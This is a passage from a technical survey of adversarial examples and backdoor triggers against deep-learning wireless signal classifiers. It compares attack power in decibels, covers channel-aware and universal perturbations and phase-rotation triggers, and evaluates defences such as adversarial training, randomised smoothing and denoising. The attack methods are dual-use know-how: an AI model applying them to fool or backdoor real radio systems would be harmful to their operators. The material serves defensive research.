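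Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, added a simulated fading channel between the attacker and the receiver. They tested the VT-CNN2 classifier at an SNR of 10 dB, so a perturbation as strong as the noise was 10 dB weaker than the signal. Low-power perturbations computed without accounting for the channel barely reduced accuracy, because they reached the receiver with the wrong phase and strength.

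An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it. If the channel multiplies a sample by h, sending δ/h makes the perturbation arrive as δ, but this uses most of the attacker's power where the channel is weakest. Kim and colleagues did better by sending h*·δ, where h* is the complex conjugate of h. The perturbation then arrives as |h|²δ, which has the same phase as δ and is strongest where the channel is best.

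A perturbation made for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. One transmission could fool both receivers only if the attacker designed it for both channels together. Knowing the channel also helped the attacker more than knowing the exact signal. This is a disadvantage for the attacker, because channel measurements are much harder to collect than typical signals.

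Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, assumed that the attacker cannot control the phase at which the perturbation arrives, and gave it a random rotation. They also considered a defense for when the attacker always sends the same waveform. The defender can transmit known signals, called pilots, and subtract them from what arrives to estimate the attacker's waveform, then remove it.

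Bahramali and colleagues trained a network to generate a new perturbation each time, so that a receiver could not easily estimate the perturbation and subtract it. These perturbations worked no better than a single fixed waveform against an undefended modulation classifier at an SNR of 10 dB. When the receiver subtracted its estimate, the generated perturbations reduced accuracy from 69% to 23%, while the single waveform reduced it only to 67%.

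### Timing, knowledge and reuse

An attacker who uses adversarial examples does not need access to training, but has to find a weakness the trained network already has. The phase-rotation backdoor requires no knowledge of the network, whereas an adversarial example requires the gradients of the victim's network or of a similar substitute. The substitute has to match the victim's network closely when the attack accounts for the wireless channel. When Kim and colleagues used a substitute with an extra layer and gave the attacker only limited knowledge of the channel, the attack at high power did about as well as one that ignored the channel.

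Unlike a backdoor attacker, an attacker who uses adversarial examples cannot train the network to tolerate the channel's distortions, and so has to find a perturbation that works under many different distortions. Kim and colleagues found one by simulating many channels, computing a perturbation for each, and keeping what the perturbations had in common.

A universal perturbation is the adversarial attack most like a backdoor trigger, because the attacker prepares each once and can use it on any signal. The universal perturbation needed a power 10 dB below the signal to halve the accuracy of a clean network. The jointly trained trigger was 19 dB below the signal, about an eighth of the perturbation's power, and made the network give every triggered signal the label the attacker chose. The two experiments used different datasets and SNRs, so the 9 dB difference is only a rough indication of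 what an attacker gains by poisoning the training, but the control over the label is a clear advantage.

A trigger search on a clean radio model may therefore find an ordinary universal perturbation, which is another reason to compare the result with those from clean models of the same design.

Training a new network on trusted data removes the backdoor, but a universal perturbation computed on the old network may well fool the new one, since Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation transferred between two quite different network designs.

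Some classifiers can be fooled without a backdoor or an adversarial example. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) used six software-defined radios: four legitimate devices, a receiver and an attacker. The attacker recorded the legitimate devices' signals and replayed them, without poisoning any data or computing any perturbation. The paper reports that this untargeted impersonation succeeded 95.96% of the time, partly because the classifier was closed-set, meaning it had to label every signal as one of the devices it knew. The paper calls the weakness a backdoor, although nobody planted it. The network had learned features of the room and the signal as well as the hardware, and it labeled many signals recorded later as coming from one particular wrong device.

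### The sizes in decibels

A common limit for adversarial images is a change of 8/255 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the largest change allowed is 20·log₁₀(0.0314/0.5), or about −24 dB relative to the image.

Rotating a signal by θ changes each sample s to e^(jθ)s, so the difference between the rotated and original signals has |e^(jθ) − 1|² = 4·sin²(θ/2) times the original signal's power. This ratio is 0.030 for a 10-degree rotation and 0.59 for a 45-degree rotation. The table compares these values with the other attacks.

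| Change to the input | Power relative to the input | In decibels | Extra transmit power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 8/255 in every pixel | 0.004 | −24 dB | Does not apply |
| Jointly trained trigger | 0.012 | −19 dB | Yes, if the attacker adds it to another signal |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 0.030 | −15 dB | None |
| FGSM, accuracy below guessing | 0.1 | −10 dB | Yes |
| Universal perturbation, accuracy halved | 0.1 | −10 dB | Yes |
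| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.59 | −2 dB | None |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 2 | +3 dB | None |

(The rotations cost nothing only because the attacker is sending the signal in the first place.)

By this measure, the radio attacks are larger than the image attack, and a 45-degree rotation is much larger. A larger change is not always a more effective trigger. The 90-degree rotation in the last row produces a difference with twice the signal's power, but it is useless as a trigger because it maps the 16QAM grid onto itself. A 10-degree rotation can work, even though the difference it produces is 18 dB smaller.

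A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number, the length of the difference between two inputs. For radio, the norm that corresponds to power is useful when the attacker sends the perturbation separately, because it gives the energy that has to reach the receiver. Together with the noise power, it also limits how reliably any classifier could detect a weak trigger. It does not measure the drawbacks for an attacker who alters their own signal, or distinguish a change shared by all samples from one concentrated in a few, like the jointly trained trigger.

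Limiting the change to each value separately, as FGSM does, suits pixels better than I/Q samples. A change of ε in both I and Q has a magnitude of 1.41ε. If the carrier phase turns by 45 degrees, the same change lies entirely on one axis and exceeds the limit, although its power is the same. Whether a change stays within the limit therefore depends on the receiver's arbitrary choice of phase.

Raw limits on the change in each signal value are also hard to compare across papers. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses limits between 0.1 and 0.2 in several of its attacks but doesn't give the power of the signals. If the average power is 1, the change is at most −17 dB relative to the signal for a limit of 0.1 and −11 dB for a limit of 0.2. If the average power is different, the same limits could mean a much stronger or weaker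 attack.

### Why noise limits radio attacks more than human eyes do

The limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel is meant to ensure that a person comparing the two images sees no difference. That reasoning doesn't apply to radio receivers, because nobody looks at I/Q samples as they arrive. Someone who did look would see a noisy waveform and would not know how it should look without the noise.

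Sadeghi and Larsson propose instead calling a perturbation imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. This is a reasonable limit on power, but a machine may still detect the perturbation. Flowers and colleagues plotted a BPSK signal attacked with FGSM, and the perturbation is easy to recognise in the Q samples because it jumps between two fixed values. Bahramali and colleagues tested detection on a communication system built from neural networks, with the perturbation 6 dB below the signal. Their detector, trained to tell perturbations from Gaussian noise, scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they also trained the perturbation generator to imitate noise, the score fell to about 0.6 and the attack became slightly weaker. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), a study of covert adversarial examples, plots the perturbed signal's spectrum as well as its waveform.

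A transmitter hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper can perturb its signal only so much before the intended receiver can no longer decode the message. Flowers and colleagues found that with the perturbation 4 dB below the signal, an eavesdropper with a strong signal classified almost no BPSK transmissions correctly, while the intended receiver had no extra bit errors. With 16QAM, the same perturbation strength gave the intended receiver about 16% wrong bits even without noise, so the perturbation's norm alone does not determine whether the receiver can decode the message.

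The channel is the other limit. An attacker who edits an image file knows exactly what the network will receive. An attacker who transmits has to compute the perturbation first and accept whatever noise arrives afterwards. In one of Flowers and colleagues' examples, noise with half the power of the perturbation was enough to restore the correct label on average, though in others it was not. Small errors in timing and frequency had more consistent effects:

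- With the perturbation 12 dB below the signal, starting the recording four samples late raised the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points.
- A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised it by about 10 points.

A perturbation no stronger than the noise can make a network mislabel a signal that it classifies correctly despite the noise, because an attacker can put all the perturbation's power in a direction that changes the label. A recording of 128 samples has 256 values, and random noise spreads its power evenly over 256 independent directions, so on average only 1/256 of it (24 dB below the total) falls in any one of them. This advantage is largest when the attacker knows the received signal exactly. An unknown phase or delay reduces it by turning the perturbation away from the direction that changes the label.

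The same noise and fading affect backdoor triggers, though an unknown phase does the most harm to triggers that rotate the signal, and an unexpected delay does the most harm to those that add a waveform.

### Whether adversarial training helps against backdoors

In adversarial training, the defender computes adversarial examples during training, gives them the labels of the originals and trains the network on them. It is the standard defence for images, and researchers often use it as the baseline for radio. Liu et al. and Bahramali et al. tested it against adversarial examples, not backdoors, so the evidence about backdoors is indirect.

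Adversarial training could in principle stop a weak trigger. If the trigger fits within the limit ε, adding it to a clean 16QAM signal is one of the changes the defender trains the classifier to ignore, so the label should stay 16QAM. The attacker's poisoned examples instead train the classifier to give signals with the trigger the target label, but clean examples usually outnumber poisoned ones.

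Most published triggers are too large to be covered by adversarial training with the limit of 0.16 that Liu and colleagues used. On a 16QAM signal with an average power of 1, a 10-degree rotation moves the Q value of the point (3, 1) by 0.17, just outside the limit, and a 45-degree rotation moves it several times as far. At the same signal power, the jointly trained trigger typically changes I or Q by at least 0.25 in the samples it alters. A higher limit would cover more triggers but make the network less accurate on clean signals.

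Adversarial training might strengthen a backdoor that uses a large trigger. The defender does not know which examples are poisoned, so the adversarial copies of a poisoned example keep its false label. The network then learns to give the target label to signals close to the poisoned example too, which could make the backdoor more tolerant of noise.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that the protection does not extend far beyond the attack used in training. They trained a classifier of 24 modulations against PGD at an SNR of 10 dB. Judging from the improvements they report over this classifier, its accuracy was about 64% on clean signals and at most 35% under PGD. Its accuracy was 30% and 32% against the strongest settings of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two methods not used in training. A backdoor trigger differs even more from the training attack, because the attacker chooses it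 freely rather than computing it from the gradient.

Retraining on a recovered trigger is a more direct remedy, but the defender has to find the trigger first.

### Other defences

Randomised smoothing trains the network on extra copies of each signal with a little random noise added. At test time, the defender can also classify several noisy copies of an incoming signal and count each result as a vote. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, an attacked 64QAM signal got 14 votes for 64QAM and 6 for 16QAM, which was too close for 95% confidence, so the classifier gave no answer. In another, all 20 votes were for the correct label.

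Sagduyu and colleagues note that this defence assumes the attacker perturbs test data. A clear vote among noisy copies of a signal shows only that small changes don't alter the label, which may still be wrong. If the network has learned to recognise a trigger despite the noise, every copy of a triggered signal will get the target label, and the defence will certify that wrong label with high confidence. STRIP treats the same stability as a warning sign, so it could flag a signal that this defence certifies.

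Liu and colleagues' own defence cleans the signal before classification. They train a second network on mixtures

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·n,

where x is a clean signal, n is random noise and t runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only signal). The network learns to recover x from the mixture. The defender then feeds it each incoming signal as if it were a mixture with t = 0.85, and classifies the output.

The table compares three choices of t, with the limit on the two gradient attacks set at 0.2.

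| t | Clean signals | PGD | Iterative method with momentum | Carlini–Wagner, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 28.8% | 36.3% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 37.1% | 22.8% | 61.3% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 34.1% | 19.2% | 70.7% |

Lowering t removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. With t set to 0.85, the method outperformed adversarial training on clean signals and under every attack tested. It trained in 1.2 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.7 hours for adversarial training.

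These figures are probably too favourable, because Liu and colleagues report no attack designed to get past the cleaning network. AutoAttack, a demanding test that combines four attacks, did less damage than plain PGD at the same limits. This may be because the attacks targeted only the classifier, and the cleaning network then disrupted the more finely tuned attacks more. An attacker who knows about the cleaning network could compute gradients through both it and the classifier.

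Cleaning a signal might remove a backdoor trigger that is a weak added waveform, depending on what data the cleaning network was trained on. If the defender trains the network on the poisoned dataset, it will learn to treat triggered signals as clean and leave the trigger in place. Training it on trusted data avoids this problem, though nobody appears to have tested such a network on a radio backdoor.

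Estimating a fixed trigger from the pilots and subtracting it should work for the same reason that Bahramali and colleagues' pilot method works on a fixed perturbation. However, the attacker has to transmit the trigger while the receiver is measuring, and a trigger inside the attacker's own signal never appears on the pilots.

Flowers and colleagues suggest classifying several versions of a signal with different time and frequency offsets, because adversarial examples are sensitive to both. The same check could expose a waveform trigger that works only at one position. It would miss a trigger that works anywhere in the recording, and probably also one that rotates the signal, because every shifted version is rotated by the same angle.

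*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) builds detection into the classifier. The network has an extra input element that indicates whether a signal is adversarial, and an eavesdropper can treat the label as unreliable when the signal is flagged. If the attacker has poisoned the network's training, the indicator comes from the same compromised network as the label, so a defender should not rely on it to detect a backdoor.

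Most backdoor defences do not work against adversarial examples. Screening the training data, checking a file's origin and pruning idle units all target something the attacker left in the data or the model, and an attacker who only perturbs test signals leaves nothing there. An operator who has ruled out a backdoor therefore still needs to test the classifier with adversarial examples, preferably sent through a separate channel at a stated power.
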